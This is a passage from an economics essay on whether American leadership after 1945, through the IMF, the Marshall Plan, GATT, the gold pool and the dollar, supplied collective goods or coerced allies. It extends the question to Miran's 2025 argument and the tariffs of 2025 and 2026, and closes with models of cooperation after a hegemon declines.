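The United States kept a strong voting position at the IMF and the World Bank. A country's IMF quota determined its contribution, its access to loans and its votes, according to the Bretton Woods Committee, a non-profit group in Washington. The American maximum of $2.75 billion was 31 per cent of all quotas. In 2025 the economics website MacroScan reported that important IMF decisions still needed 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with more than 15 per cent, could block them. The World Bank's rules, reproduced in the *Bretton Woods Agreement Act*, required three-quarters of the votes to raise its capital of $10 billion, so any country with more than a quarter could veto an increase.

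The American contribution bought influence over the institutions as well as the collective good, whereas Bob's money in the streetlight example bought only light. This influence was a private benefit that grew with the size of the quota.

### The loan that failed and the grants that followed

The IMF was too small to finance Europe's recovery, so the United States financed much of it directly. In 1946 it lent Britain $3.75 billion. Canada lent a third as much despite its far smaller economy, which looks odd given Olson's prediction that the largest member would bear a disproportionate burden. But Canada traded about four times as much as the United States relative to its output, so it had more to lose if its customers could not pay.

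The loans were meant to let Britain join the new system and make the pound convertible, so that foreigners who earned pounds could exchange them for dollars. This would help American exporters, since an Indian firm paid in pounds could then buy American machinery. Britain restored convertibility on 15 July 1947. Holders of pounds rushed to exchange them, British reserves drained away, and the government suspended convertibility on 20 August. According to Eichengreen, Britain restored convertibility because the United States insisted on it, and the attempt failed partly because the United States would not supply the money to defend the pound.

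Europe's underlying problem was a shortage of dollars. It needed American equipment to rebuild its industry, but could sell little in return until it had rebuilt. The American trade surplus reached $10.1 billion in 1947, more than three times the maximum that the United States could be required to provide through the IMF.

The Marshall Plan filled much of the gap with grants of $11.6 billion between mid-1948 and mid-1952. European countries also devalued their currencies from September 1949, which made their exports cheaper, and the Korean War led the American government to spend heavily abroad. By 1952 the trade surplus had fallen to $2.6 billion.

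The grants and the British loan together came to about $15.4 billion, two-thirds of the sum that the Americans had refused to risk under Keynes's plan. That plan would have let other governments decide when to draw on the American economy, whereas under the Marshall Plan Congress controlled the money and American officials could attach conditions. Eichengreen reports revisionist historians' argument that American officials used the aid to obtain equal trading treatment for Germany, IMF oversight of European exchange rates and Swiss links with the organisation that coordinated the recovery.

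Economists disagree about how much the plan achieved. Its direct effect on growth was probably small. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country receives aid worth 2.5 per cent of its output and spends all of it on machinery, and each dollar of machinery adds 20 cents a year to production. A year's aid then raises output by half a per cent, which is useful but too little to explain a boom.

Aid may do more when it removes a bottleneck. For example, a small shipment of cotton can restart a mill that has looms and workers but nothing to spin or weave. In 1947, industrial production in the western zones of Germany was 34 per cent of its 1938 level. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, cites Borchardt and Buchheim's argument that raw materials bought with Marshall aid sped up the recovery of West German manufacturing.

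De Long and Eichengreen gave more weight to the Marshall Plan's conditions than to its cash, because they thought the plan worked by pushing governments to dismantle controls and reform their economies. Crafts (2011) describes this as a response to the historian Alan Milward, who argued that the aid did little for growth and that the United States could not rebuild Europe to its own design. Both sides agree that the money alone did not transform Europe. The EH.net article adds that most of the indirect effects were probably temporary and that their size is doubtful. Eichengreen is more confident about the effect on trade, and thinks Europe could not have relaxed its import restrictions so quickly without American help.

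### An open market, with exceptions

In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which governments negotiated tariffs in a series of rounds. They typically bargained with the main supplier of each product, and the most-favoured-nation rule then gave small exporters the same tariff cut.

Trade grew quickly. By Webb and Krasner's figures, its volume rose by 5.9 per cent a year from 1949 to 1953 and by 9.0 per cent a year in the 1960s, while world output rose by 4.9 and 6.2 per cent respectively. Recovery would have increased trade even without tariff cuts, so GATT was not responsible for all of this growth. Liberalisation also did not depend on an overwhelming American lead. The Tokyo Round, which completed the reduction of tariffs to a minor obstacle between industrial countries, ended in the late 1970s, when that lead had narrowed considerably. Governments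 also kept many restrictions, and formal agreements to limit trade in textiles date from the mid-1950s.

The United States accepted discrimination against its own goods. European governments short of dollars restricted imports from the United States more tightly than imports from one another, which reduced American exporters' sales. A French factory might have to buy a Belgian machine even when an American one was better or cheaper. Europe and Japan also gave special incentives to firms that exported to the American market, where American manufacturers had to compete with them.

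Tolerating these departures from open trade made economic sense for a while. A country that saved dollars on cars could spend them on machine tools, and one that earned more dollars needed less aid. But Krasner argued in 1976, and again later with Webb, that the United States tolerated them for a political reason, to keep Western Europe and Japan within its sphere of influence.

### Did the United States pay for the world or for its allies?

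Few of the American contributions were true collective goods, because the United States could usually influence who received them.

| Contribution | Who paid | Who gained | Who could be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF lending | Members, with the United States paying most | Borrowers and the countries that traded with them | Non-members, and members that failed to meet the conditions |
| 1946 loans | The United States and Canada | Britain and its suppliers | Any country the lenders did not choose |
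| Marshall Plan | American taxpayers | European recipients, and American firms that sold to them | Any country, from the grants but not from the wider effects of Europe's recovery |
| Access to the American market | American firms that competed with imports | Foreign exporters and American buyers | Any country, though GATT limited discrimination between members |

The Soviet bloc stayed outside almost all of this. Webb and Krasner stress that post-war economic cooperation took place only among countries on the American side of the Cold War. They argue that the collective-goods version of the theory cannot explain this pattern, because it assumes a state cares only about its own gains. A state with a dangerous rival also has to consider how much the rival gains. On this view, the United States wanted its allies to prosper because their prosperity strengthened its side.

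The timing supports the security explanation. The United States limited its IMF obligation to $2.75 billion in 1944, before the break with the Soviet Union, but began to give away four times as much in 1948, with the Cold War under way. In 1931, Hoover had thought it preposterous to expect Congress to guarantee a loan to Germany, but he could not cite a Soviet threat, as his successors could.

The timing is not conclusive, because Europe's need for dollars was also more obvious by 1948 and American politicians had the Depression to learn from. The two motives can also work together. Suppose that European recovery was worth $8 billion to the United States in trade and that the grants cost $11.6 billion. With only the trade benefit, the United States would fail Olson's test and would not pay alone. If keeping Western Europe out of Soviet hands was worth another $10 billion, the total benefit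 would be $18 billion and the United States would pass the test.

The Cold War explains who received American help, and why the United States accepted such lopsided terms of trade, better than the collective-goods argument does. That argument is still useful within the alliance, where one country's recovery created customers for the others, whoever had paid for it. But a leader with these mixed motives supplies the good to its friends, and its willingness to pay may depend on having an enemy.

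### How supplying dollars weakened the dollar

The stable dollar came closer to a true collective good than any other American contribution. It rested on the US Treasury's promise to exchange dollars for gold, an exchange open only to governments and central banks.

As trade grew, governments wanted larger reserves. Gold production could not keep up, so they held more dollars. Eichengreen reports that world reserves rose by 29 per cent between 1949 and 1958, and that dollars made up about half of the increase. Foreigners could accumulate those dollars only because Americans spent, lent and gave more abroad than they received.

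The economist Robert Triffin saw the danger as early as 1947. Each new dollar in a foreign central bank was another claim on American gold, while the stock of gold stayed the same or shrank. In 1949 the United States had gold worth six times the dollars held by foreign governments. By 1959 its gold was worth only as much as the dollars held by all foreigners, including private holders, and by the mid-1960s it no longer covered even the dollars held by foreign governments.

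Triffin's argument became known as a dilemma. If the United States stopped sending dollars abroad, the world would run short of reserves, and countries might cut their imports and let prices fall. If it continued, foreign governments would eventually doubt its promise to exchange dollars for gold and rush to exchange theirs. Triffin proposed a new international money to do the job of Keynes's bancor. The dollar was now under threat because the United States had insisted on a role for gold at Bretton Woods, when it owned most of the world's supply.

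Kindleberger was among those who disagreed. In 1966, he argued with Emile Despres and Walter Salant that the United States was acting as the world's banker. Europeans borrowed from it long-term and kept short-term deposits there, so its deficit largely reflected demand for a useful service. A sound bank always owes its depositors more than it has in the vault. Before 1914, the Bank of England kept its promise to pay in gold with reserves of less than 5 per cent.

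Such a bank needs its depositors' trust, and American inflation damaged that trust. Inflation began to rise in 1965, as the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, accommodated the government's spending on the Vietnam War and new social programmes. Bordo and colleagues point out that the system ended in inflation, whereas Triffin had predicted deflation. They think it might have lasted much longer if American policy had been more careful. Still, Triffin had identified a real weakness, since the system became less able to survive mistakes as the gold behind each dollar shrank every year.

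### Sharing the burden in the gold pool

In October 1960, speculators who expected John F. Kennedy to win the presidency and spend freely pushed the price of gold in London as high as $40 an ounce. A price that far above the official $35 suggested that the United States might not keep its promise to sell at that rate. It also let central banks profit by buying American gold, which cost about $35.20 in London after a small charge and shipping, and reselling it there at the market price.

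The Americans and the British first sold gold to bring the price down. In 1961 the United States asked other countries to share the work, and eight central banks formed the gold pool. The other members decided how much to offer and the United States matched their total, so it provided half of the initial $270 million. West Germany provided 11 per cent of the $270 million, Britain, France and Italy 9 per cent each, and Switzerland, the Netherlands and Belgium 4 per cent each. The Bank of England bought gold for the pool when the price was low and sold it when the price approached $35.20.

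The arrangement worked well for several years. From 1962 to 1965 the pool bought $1.4 billion more gold than it sold, which Bordo and colleagues take as evidence that the dollar was not under constant pressure.

The pool's members had agreed not to buy gold on the open market, but they could still buy it from the US Treasury. France bought large amounts after President Charles de Gaulle attacked the dollar's role in February 1965, and in June 1967 it quietly stopped contributing to the pool. Members also made no promises about their economic policies. The Europeans helped to hold down the price of gold while American inflation gave people more reason to buy it.

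The decisive shock behind the pool's collapse was Britain's devaluation of the pound on 18 November 1967. The pound was the second most important reserve currency, and once it had fallen, speculators expected the dollar to follow. French free-riding does not appear to explain the collapse. Using records of the pool's sales and of central banks' purchases from the Treasury, Bordo and colleagues found that France had little effect on the pool's operations.

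The pool sold $387 million of gold that November and $307 million in December, compared with $64 million in October. Its sales accounted for three-quarters of the fall in American gold reserves in the last three months of the year. On 14 March 1968 it lost $372 million in a day, more than its entire original fund. The London market closed the next day, and the members abandoned the pool. They would keep trading gold with each other at $35 an ounce but let the market set the private price.

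From 1965 until the London Gold Pool ended, its members exchanged about $3.7 billion of gold for dollars, and the United States supplied half of that gold. Everyone who relied on fixed exchange rates benefited, including countries that contributed nothing. The pool could not have excluded them, because there was only one London gold price.

### August 1971

Governments that kept their dollars instead of exchanging them for gold were also supporting the system. Suppose a central bank exchanged $350 million for 10 million ounces of gold. If the United States later doubled the official price, the gold would be worth $700 million. If the price stayed the same, the bank could sell the gold for about what it had paid, losing only the interest it would have earned on the dollars. Economists call this a one-way bet. Each central bank had good reason to take it, but if they all did, the dollar's link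 to gold would break.

Many governments held back from exchanging their dollars for gold. Eichengreen thinks that some of them wanted to preserve fixed exchange rates as a collective good and accepted limited costs to do so. Others had less choice, such as West Germany, which agreed in 1967 not to exchange any more dollars for gold after the United States threatened to withdraw some of its troops. The United States could not exclude West Germany from the benefits of a stable dollar, but it obtained a contribution by threatening to withhold military protection.

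The United States might have eased the strain by raising the official price of gold, since at $70 an ounce its reserves would have been worth twice as many dollars. Eichengreen doubts that the relief would have lasted. A higher price would not have stopped dollar claims from growing again, and governments that had seen one increase would have expected another and bought gold sooner.

The outflow of dollars grew rapidly after 1969. West Germany stopped supporting the dollar in May 1971 and let its own currency rise. In early August, France and Britain indicated that they would exchange dollars for gold. On 15 August President Richard Nixon ended this convertibility, and by March 1973 the major currencies no longer had fixed exchange rates.

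The United States had promised to exchange dollars for gold as part of an international agreement, but it withdrew the promise alone. West Germany had kept its dollars at American request and could no longer claim gold for them, while France had already exchanged many of its own. The more cooperative ally was left worse off, which gives states a reason to refuse when a leader asks for their support in future.

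### Leadership or cooperation?

Eichengreen regards the early post-war years as the clearest case of a dominant country doing what Kindleberger wanted. But he thinks such cases are rare, because a country can do this alone only if it is far stronger than any rival. By the 1960s, the United States needed help from a group of ten rich countries to rescue currencies in trouble.

He finds even less support for the theory in the classical gold standard, which its proponents attribute to British leadership. Britain's example encouraged countries to adopt gold in the 1870s, but they did so mainly because new silver discoveries threatened them with inflation. When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, money flowed to London. Other European central banks raised their own rates to protect their reserves, and the combined increases drew money out of poorer countries outside Europe. Europe as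 a group enjoyed stability, while Latin America and other regions bore the crises. The system was more an arrangement among several strong countries, partly at the expense of weak ones, than something one leader provided.

Eichengreen concludes that the leader's efforts to stabilise the Bretton Woods system tended to undermine its own ability to do so later. The best-supported reason is Triffin's problem. A more speculative reason is that an overvalued dollar made American exports too expensive and slowed the country's growth.

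American policy also reduced the country's dominance, because the United States wanted Western Europe and Japan to recover and they did. On Webb and Krasner's figures, the American economy was more than eight times the size of West Germany's in 1953 and less than five times in 1970. Over the same period, it went from seventeen times the size of Japan's to three and a half times. By 1970 the United States held 15.5 per cent of the reserves of IMF members, and West Germany held 14.6 per cent.

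## Does a dominant power serve the others or exploit them?

A dominant state can supply a collective good while putting pressure on its partners. In 1967 the United States stopped West Germany from exchanging its dollars for gold by threatening to withdraw troops, yet West Germany also benefited from the fixed exchange rates that this helped to preserve. Snidal's two versions of hegemonic stability theory differ over whether weaker states have to contribute. A benevolent hegemon supplies the good alone, and every country gains. A coercive hegemon also supplies the good but makes weaker states contribute, much as a government taxes its citizens. Eichengreen points out that in the coercive version most or even all of the benefit may go to the hegemon.

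### Why stability does not settle the question

Bob's streetlight is equally bright whether he charges Sally nothing, 30 or 60. Trade can likewise grow and currencies hold steady whether a hegemon serves weaker states or exploits them. To tell which it is doing, one has to compare how those states fare with how they would have fared without it. Sally was better off with the light when Bob charged her 30, but not when he charged her 60. Historians cannot observe a post-war world without American leadership, so they have to guess how weaker states would have fared in one.

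Consent is not a reliable guide either. Sally values the light at 40, so if she agrees to pay 60, even without protest, Bob must be threatening her with something else, such as blocking the road to her house. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* argues that genuine consent is hard to identify when one state is much stronger, because the weaker one may have had no other option.

Coercion does not prove exploitation, however. Every government collects taxes under threat of punishment, and many taxpayers still think they get a fair bargain. Even a selfish ruler may supply many public goods. Olson argued in 1993 that a secure autocrat has reason to provide them because prosperous subjects pay more tax.

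The terms of the arrangement are evidence of whether a leader serves other countries or exploits them. If it is sharing the cost of a collective good, its charges should not exceed that cost and should fall mainly on the countries that benefit. If it is exploiting its position, the charges should fall mainly on the countries least able to resist. How other countries act when the leader grows weaker is also evidence, because those that gained from the arrangement have reason to keep it going and those that lost have reason to leave.

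### Are a leader's threats believable?

A coercive hegemon needs threats that others believe, and Eichengreen's devaluation game suggests that a country's size can make its threats less believable. In the earlier example, a devaluation took 4 units of output from the other country and did 6 units of damage, which the two countries shared in proportion to their size. If the other country retaliates, it wins back the 4 units but causes another 6 units of damage. It therefore retaliates only if its share of the added damage is less than 4 units, which requires it to be less than two-thirds of the combined economy.

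| Leader's share of the two economies | Small country's gain if the leader does nothing | Leader's loss if it does nothing | Leader's loss if it retaliates | Leader's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | Retaliate |
| 60% | 1.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 | Retaliate |
| 70% | 2.2 | 8.2 | 8.4 | Do nothing |
| 80% | 2.8 | 8.8 | 9.6 | Do nothing |
| 90% | 3.4 | 9.4 | 10.8 | Do nothing |

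As the leader grows, the small country gains more by devaluing and has less to fear from retaliation. Eichengreen compares the leader to a dominant firm in a cartel. If a firm that sells 80 units cuts its price by $1 to punish a rival that sells 20, it loses $80 on its existing sales while the rival loses only $20.

The leader would therefore rather pay the small country to stay, but the amount is open to bargaining. With 80 per cent of the combined economy, the leader gains from any payment below 8.8, so the small country can hold out for far more than the 2.8 it would gain by devaluing. Eichengreen adds that the prospect of such payments gives countries more reason to threaten to leave.

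Olson made a similar point when he doubted that a large member could credibly threaten to buy less of a collective good. But *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plumper, 1997) quotes a passage in which he also allowed that a leader whom others trust or fear can sometimes arrange a bargain that leaves everyone better off, though he thought this was not certain.

The game assumes that the countries meet only once and that the small one knows what retaliation would cost the leader, but neither is true of real governments. Eichengreen cites an argument by Alt and colleagues that large countries are best placed to build a reputation for retaliating. In the example with an 80 per cent share, retaliating costs the leader only 0.8 more than doing nothing, while deterring a later devaluation would save it 8.8. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-eleven chance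 of preventing another devaluation. A leader with dozens of small partners has more to gain from retaliating because it has many later devaluations to prevent.

Small countries may also have more to lose from disorder, because they tend to trade more relative to their size. In the same example, the small country would stay without any threat or payment if its loss from disorder, relative to its size, were more than about 3.3 times the loss assumed here.

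Retaliation in this game also hurts the leader, because it damages a monetary system the leader uses. Carrying out a threat does the leader less harm when it can target one country at a time, for instance by closing its market or its banks to that country.

### How much can a leader demand?

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) model this kind of pressure in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. A hegemon threatens to cut off another country's access to trade or financial services unless that country does what the hegemon wants. The country complies as long as complying is less harmful than being cut off, so the hegemon's power depends on how good the country's alternatives are.

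Suppose losing access to the hegemon's banks and market would cost a country 30 a year. The hegemon can demand anything up to 30. But the country could reduce that loss to 12 by spending 5 a year on other suppliers. If it expects the hegemon to demand the maximum, it is better off spending the 5, because its total cost falls from 30 to 17. The hegemon then collects 12 instead of 30, and the country spends 5 on arrangements that nobody would otherwise have wanted.

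In this example, the hegemon would do better to restrain itself. If it could convince the country that it would never demand more than 16, the country would not bother with other suppliers, and the hegemon would collect 16 instead of 12. But once the country depends on it, the hegemon will be tempted to demand 30.

Efforts to reduce dependence can also spread. A payment network is more useful when more people are on it, so each country that leaves gives the others less reason to stay. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that countries acting separately break up the world economy more than is good for them as a group. They also find that a hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches control of the entire supply of something, so a country may gain a lot of security by finding other sources for a small part of what it buys. They estimate that American power rests mainly on financial services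 and Chinese power mainly on manufacturing.

The limit of 30 in the example is what a country would lose by leaving a system that its trading partners already use. If the hegemon had never built the system, the country might have had a regional one that was nearly as good. The country can therefore have good reasons to comply with every demand and still be worse off than it would have been without the hegemon.

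### The privilege of issuing the dollar

A leader can also profit without threatening anyone. In the 1960s the French finance minister Valéry Giscard d'Estaing complained that the dollar gave the United States an "exorbitant privilege". Foreigners want dollars for trade and reserves, so they lend to the United States on favourable terms.

Gourinchas and Rey (2007) tried to measure the advantage in *From World Banker to World Venture Capitalist*. They found that from 1952 to 2004 the United States earned about two percentage points a year more on its foreign assets than it paid on its foreign liabilities. A country with such a gap can owe more abroad than it owns there and still receive more income than it pays. For example, a country that owes $100 billion at 3 per cent and owns $90 billion of foreign assets earning 5 per cent pays $3 billion a year and receives $4.5 billion.

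The size of the gap is in dispute. Curcuru, Dvorak and Warnock argued in 2008 that inconsistent data had inflated it, and found no evidence that the United States could reliably earn substantially more than it paid.

The privilege can also lose the United States money. Americans tend to own risky foreign assets such as shares and factories, while foreigners hold a lot of safe American government bonds (Treasuries). In a crisis, the shares fall in value and the bonds do not. If the $90 billion in the example were all in shares that fell by 30 per cent, the country would lose $27 billion and still owe $100 billion. Gourinchas, Rey and Govillot estimated in 2010 that the United States transferred wealth worth about 19 per cent of its annual output to the rest of the world in this way during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. They called this the "exorbitant duty". On their account, the United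 States works like an insurer, collecting a premium in ordinary years and paying out in bad ones. Other countries may be paying a fair price for this insurance, but they have few other insurers to choose from.

### Miran's case for sending others the bill

In April 2025, Stephen Miran, then chair of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that the dollar is a burden that other countries should help to bear. In *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*, Miran (2025) said the United States supplies two "global public goods": a "security umbrella", and the dollar together with Treasuries, which other countries use for trade and savings.

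Miran's main complaint concerns the exchange rate. Foreign central banks and traders buy dollars whatever the state of American trade, which keeps the dollar expensive. American goods then cost more abroad and imports cost less at home. He blamed this, along with other countries' trade barriers, for persistent trade deficits and for the loss of more than a third of American manufacturing jobs since their peak. He suggested five ways for other countries to contribute:

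- accept American tariffs without retaliating
- open their markets and buy more American goods
- spend more on defence and buy more American weapons
- build factories in the United States
- send money to the US Treasury

The argument resembles Olson's disproportionate burden, but Olson's test compares a member's costs with everything it gains, including the private benefits. Miran gave those benefits more attention in an earlier essay for the investment firm Hudson Bay Capital, *A User's Guide to Restructuring the Global Trading System* (2024). He wrote that control of the dollar lets the United States freeze assets and cut foreign banks out of the financial system, and so pursue its security goals far more cheaply than by force. He described a choice between export competitiveness and financial power. The speech mentions cheaper borrowing but leaves out sanctions.

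Miran thought reserve status gave the United States only a small borrowing advantage. He cited estimates of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points but regarded them as little better than fiction, since no one can observe the United States without reserve status. Even half a point would be worth about $35 billion a year on the roughly $7 trillion of dollar reserves in official hands. Miran noted that in late 2024 every other G7 country except Britain could borrow for ten years at a lower interest rate than the United States. Those rates partly reflect expected inflation and central bank policy, but he also found that borrowing costs differed little between rich countries after removing currency risk. He suggested that the real advantage might be the ability to borrow more without pushing up interest rates.

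Other writers think Miran understates the benefits. Khazanah Research Institute's *Trump wants world to subsidise US empire* objects that he ignores long-standing complaints about exorbitant privilege. Conversable Economist's *Does the US benefit when the US dollar is the global reserve* (2025) expresses surprise at his claim, noting a threat of a 100 per cent tariff on countries that abandon the dollar. Miran's own essay mentions such threats by Trump. A government that thought the dollar's role did it more harm than good would have no reason to punish countries for abandoning it.

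The costs are uncertain too. The United States has run a deficit on its current account, which covers trade and investment income, in all but two quarters since 1982. Miran took this as evidence that foreign demand for dollar reserves had kept the dollar too strong. But a country that borrows from abroad must buy more than it sells, and its government may be doing much of the borrowing. By his figures, the federal budget deficit in 2024 was close to 7 per cent of GDP. Congress chooses to run such deficits, though foreign demand for Treasuries probably makes them easier to run.

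The dollar's reserve role has an even weaker link to the loss of factory jobs. Miran cited an estimate that trade with China eliminated between 600,000 and one million American manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2011. American manufacturing has lost more than six million jobs since its peak in 1979, so Chinese competition explains only part of the decline, and the dollar's reserve role can account for only some of that competition.

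### Who pays a tariff?

A tariff is a contribution from foreigners only if foreigners pay it. Miran argued that they do, because the exchange rate adjusts. Suppose an American firm imports a Chinese product for $100 and the government imposes a 10 per cent tariff. If the Chinese currency falls by 10 per cent and the exporter keeps its price the same in that currency, the importer pays $90 for the product and $9 in tariff, for a total of $99, about as much as before. The US Treasury receives the $9, and Chinese consumers bear the cost because their weaker currency buys less abroad.

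Miran applied this reasoning to the tariffs of Trump's first term. In 2018 and 2019 the average tariff on Chinese goods rose by 17.9 percentage points while the Chinese currency fell by 13.7 per cent, so he calculated that the currency's fall offset more than three-quarters of the tariff increase. The calculation holds only if exporters cut their dollar prices as their currency fell. Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues, whom he cites, examined the prices importers paid and found that these prices rose by the amount of the tariff. Two other groups of economists he cites reached similar conclusions.

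He replied that these studies covered a short period and that competition should eventually push dollar prices down. He also noted that shops had not passed the increase on to consumers. This would explain why inflation stayed low, but it does not show that foreigners paid, since the shops that accepted lower profits were American. In the speech, he said without qualification that China had borne the cost.

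Even if the exchange rate does adjust, Miran's aims conflict. When the currency fully offsets a tariff, imports cost Americans no more than before, so firms have no new reason to manufacture at home. Miran accepts that a government must choose between keeping prices down and changing trade. The adjustment also strengthens the dollar, and a strong dollar is the problem he set out to solve.

His essay cites an estimate that the optimal tariff for the United States is about 20 per cent, and concedes that retaliation could wipe out the gain from it. That gain would come from American buying power, so the United States could collect it even if it protected no other country and no one abroad used its currency. A request that other countries accept tariffs without retaliating therefore looks the same whether or not the money pays for a collective good.

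### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on almost every trading partner, relying on a law that gives the president emergency economic powers. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did not authorise them. Popli's *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal* (2026) describes the decision as cutting across ideological lines. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court reasoned that the law lets the president regulate imports, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a power to regulate does not necessarily include a power to tax.

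The ruling affected more than $130 billion in tariffs that the government had already collected, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That is about 15 per cent of annual American defence spending. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, says the tariffs cost each American household about $1,000 in 2025. This is roughly the revenue divided by the number of households, so the figure is right only if Americans paid nearly all the tariffs.

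The administration imposed replacement tariffs within hours under a different law. In June, ABC News reported that an appeals court had let the government keep collecting the new 10 per cent worldwide tariff while legal challenges continued (*Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*, 2026). When this temporary tariff expired in July, tariffs of 10 and 12.5 per cent replaced it on most imports, according to Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*. The new tariffs apply to 60 countries and are based on forced labor laws (Datoc, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*, 2026).

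In November 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies' policies on excess manufacturing capacity were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It proposed further tariffs, which would take effect only after a public hearing on 25 January. Almazora's *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to rebuild a tariff programme that federal courts had cut down twice that year. The rates in the table come from The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026).

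| Trading partner | Proposed rate under a trade deal or truce | Rate if the truce or talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20%, on top of about 25% from Trump's first term | 40% |
| Vietnam | 20% | 35% |
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Bangladesh | 18% | Not stated |
| India | 17% | 25% |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland | 15%, including ordinary duties | Not stated |
| Singapore | 10% | Not stated |

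Other countries have contributed in several of the ways that Miran listed. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the deals behind these rates had also lowered barriers to American exports. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion. NATO's European members have raised their defence spending, though the timing suggests that Russia was a bigger reason. China retaliated against the 2025 tariffs and restricted its exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. The two governments then agreed a truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

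The rates don't look like each country's share of the cost of collective goods. An American defence treaty protects Japan, while Switzerland is neutral, but both would pay 15 per cent. If talks failed, India's rate would rise by 8 points and Vietnam's by 15, although neither country would get more security or more use out of the dollar. The government's successive legal grounds have been an emergency, forced labour and excess capacity, rather than payment for these goods. Miran said the revenue would help pay for tax cuts and reduce the deficit.

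The pattern fits bargaining better. In his 2024 essay, Miran described a plan to sort countries into groups with different tariffs, based partly on whether they meet their NATO obligations and whether they side with China in international disputes. Access to the American market would be "a privilege that must be earned, not a right". The United States would use this access, which it can withhold, to obtain payment for protection, which it cannot easily withhold. An ally could still be better off than it would be without American protection, but that depends on the value of the protection, which cannot be determined from tariff rates.

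American voters and courts have so far restrained the policy at least as much as foreign governments have. After the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, 62 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported efforts to repeal Trump's tariffs. But the administration has replaced each tariff it has lost, and a foreign government that expects this to continue has reason to look for other export markets, even if it can tolerate its current tariff rate.

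Gundermann (2026), in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, argues that the new tariffs will also hurt American efforts to solve global excess capacity, which is the tariffs' stated purpose. Japan, South Korea and the EU would be natural partners because their own manufacturers compete with subsidised Chinese steel and electric cars, but the United States is proposing tariffs on their goods as well.

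## Can cooperation last without a dominant power?

A dominant state may lose the means to supply a collective good or decide to stop supplying it. In the 1970s, Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner warned that American decline would bring instability and closed markets. Snidal argued in 1985 that a hegemon's decline could instead leave countries better off as a group, with a more desirable division of the gains.

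His argument concerns the k-group, the smallest set of members who would gain from supplying the good together even if no one else paid. In a privileged group, one member is enough. If that member shrinks, it may take two or three members to supply the good, and they can no longer leave the job to the old leader.

### When the others can no longer count on the leader

Suppose the good in Olson's model, which costs 20 to start and 10 per unit, gives a leader 30 per cent of its value and four other members 17.5 per cent each. The leader gains slightly from buying 3.2 units alone. If the others then catch up until all five receive equal shares, no member would buy alone, but any two would gain from buying together.

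| | One leader (30%) and four others (17.5% each) | Five equal members (20% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The leader | Any two members, half each |
| Units supplied | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Total cost | 52 | 78 |
| Net gain of each payer | 12 | 19 |
| Net gain of each free-rider | 38 | 58 |
| Net gain of the whole group | 164 | 210 |

Before the decline, a smaller member that joined the leader and paid in proportion to its benefit would have gained about 23, compared with 38 for doing nothing. After the decline, a member that refuses to pay may get nothing, so it is worth paying to gain 19. The pair also buys more than the leader did, because it counts the benefit to both members when deciding how much to buy.

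The improvement depends on how much the leader was supplying. A leader with half the value would have bought 9 units, so the group would be worse off with a pair that buys 5.8.

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal's conclusion but called his defence of it ill-founded, and defended the conclusion with a different model. In their model, even the hegemon may gain from its own decline. The example above shows one way this could happen. The former leader's share of the benefit falls from 30 to 20 per cent, but its net gain rises from 12 to 19 because someone else now covers half the cost.

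### Which states will pay?

Five equal members can form ten pairs. Each member belongs to four of them and would prefer that one of the other six contribute, since it gains 58 by free-riding and only 19 by contributing. If all five refuse to contribute, they get nothing.

Hausken and Plumper found a similar conflict in a model of the United States, Japan and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union. They assumed that each one's benefit matched its share of the rich countries' output. The United States could supply the good alone at a cost of 4.2, or two of the three could supply it together at a cost of 6.6. The extra 2.4 covers bargaining and coordination. The table gives the net gains.

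| Who pays | 1960: US | 1960: EC | 1960: Japan | 1975: US | 1975: EC | 1975: Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| The United States and the EC | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 1960 the United States would have preferred to share the cost, but the EC did far better by letting it pay alone. The EC could safely refuse to share, since the United States still gained 0.8 by paying alone. By 1975 the United States would have lost by paying alone, so the EC had to choose between sharing the cost for a gain of 0.2 and gaining nothing.

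Joint supply is possible in 1975 but not certain. If the EC expects the United States to do nothing, it has no reason to contribute, because its contribution alone would cost 2.1 and supply nothing. The United States likewise has no reason to contribute if it expects the EC to do nothing. Hausken and Plumper concluded that joint leadership is more fragile than leadership by one state, especially in a crisis, and that some delay is likely while the old leader and its followers argue over how to divide the costs. They chose the cost figures themselves, so the model only illustrates the conflict.

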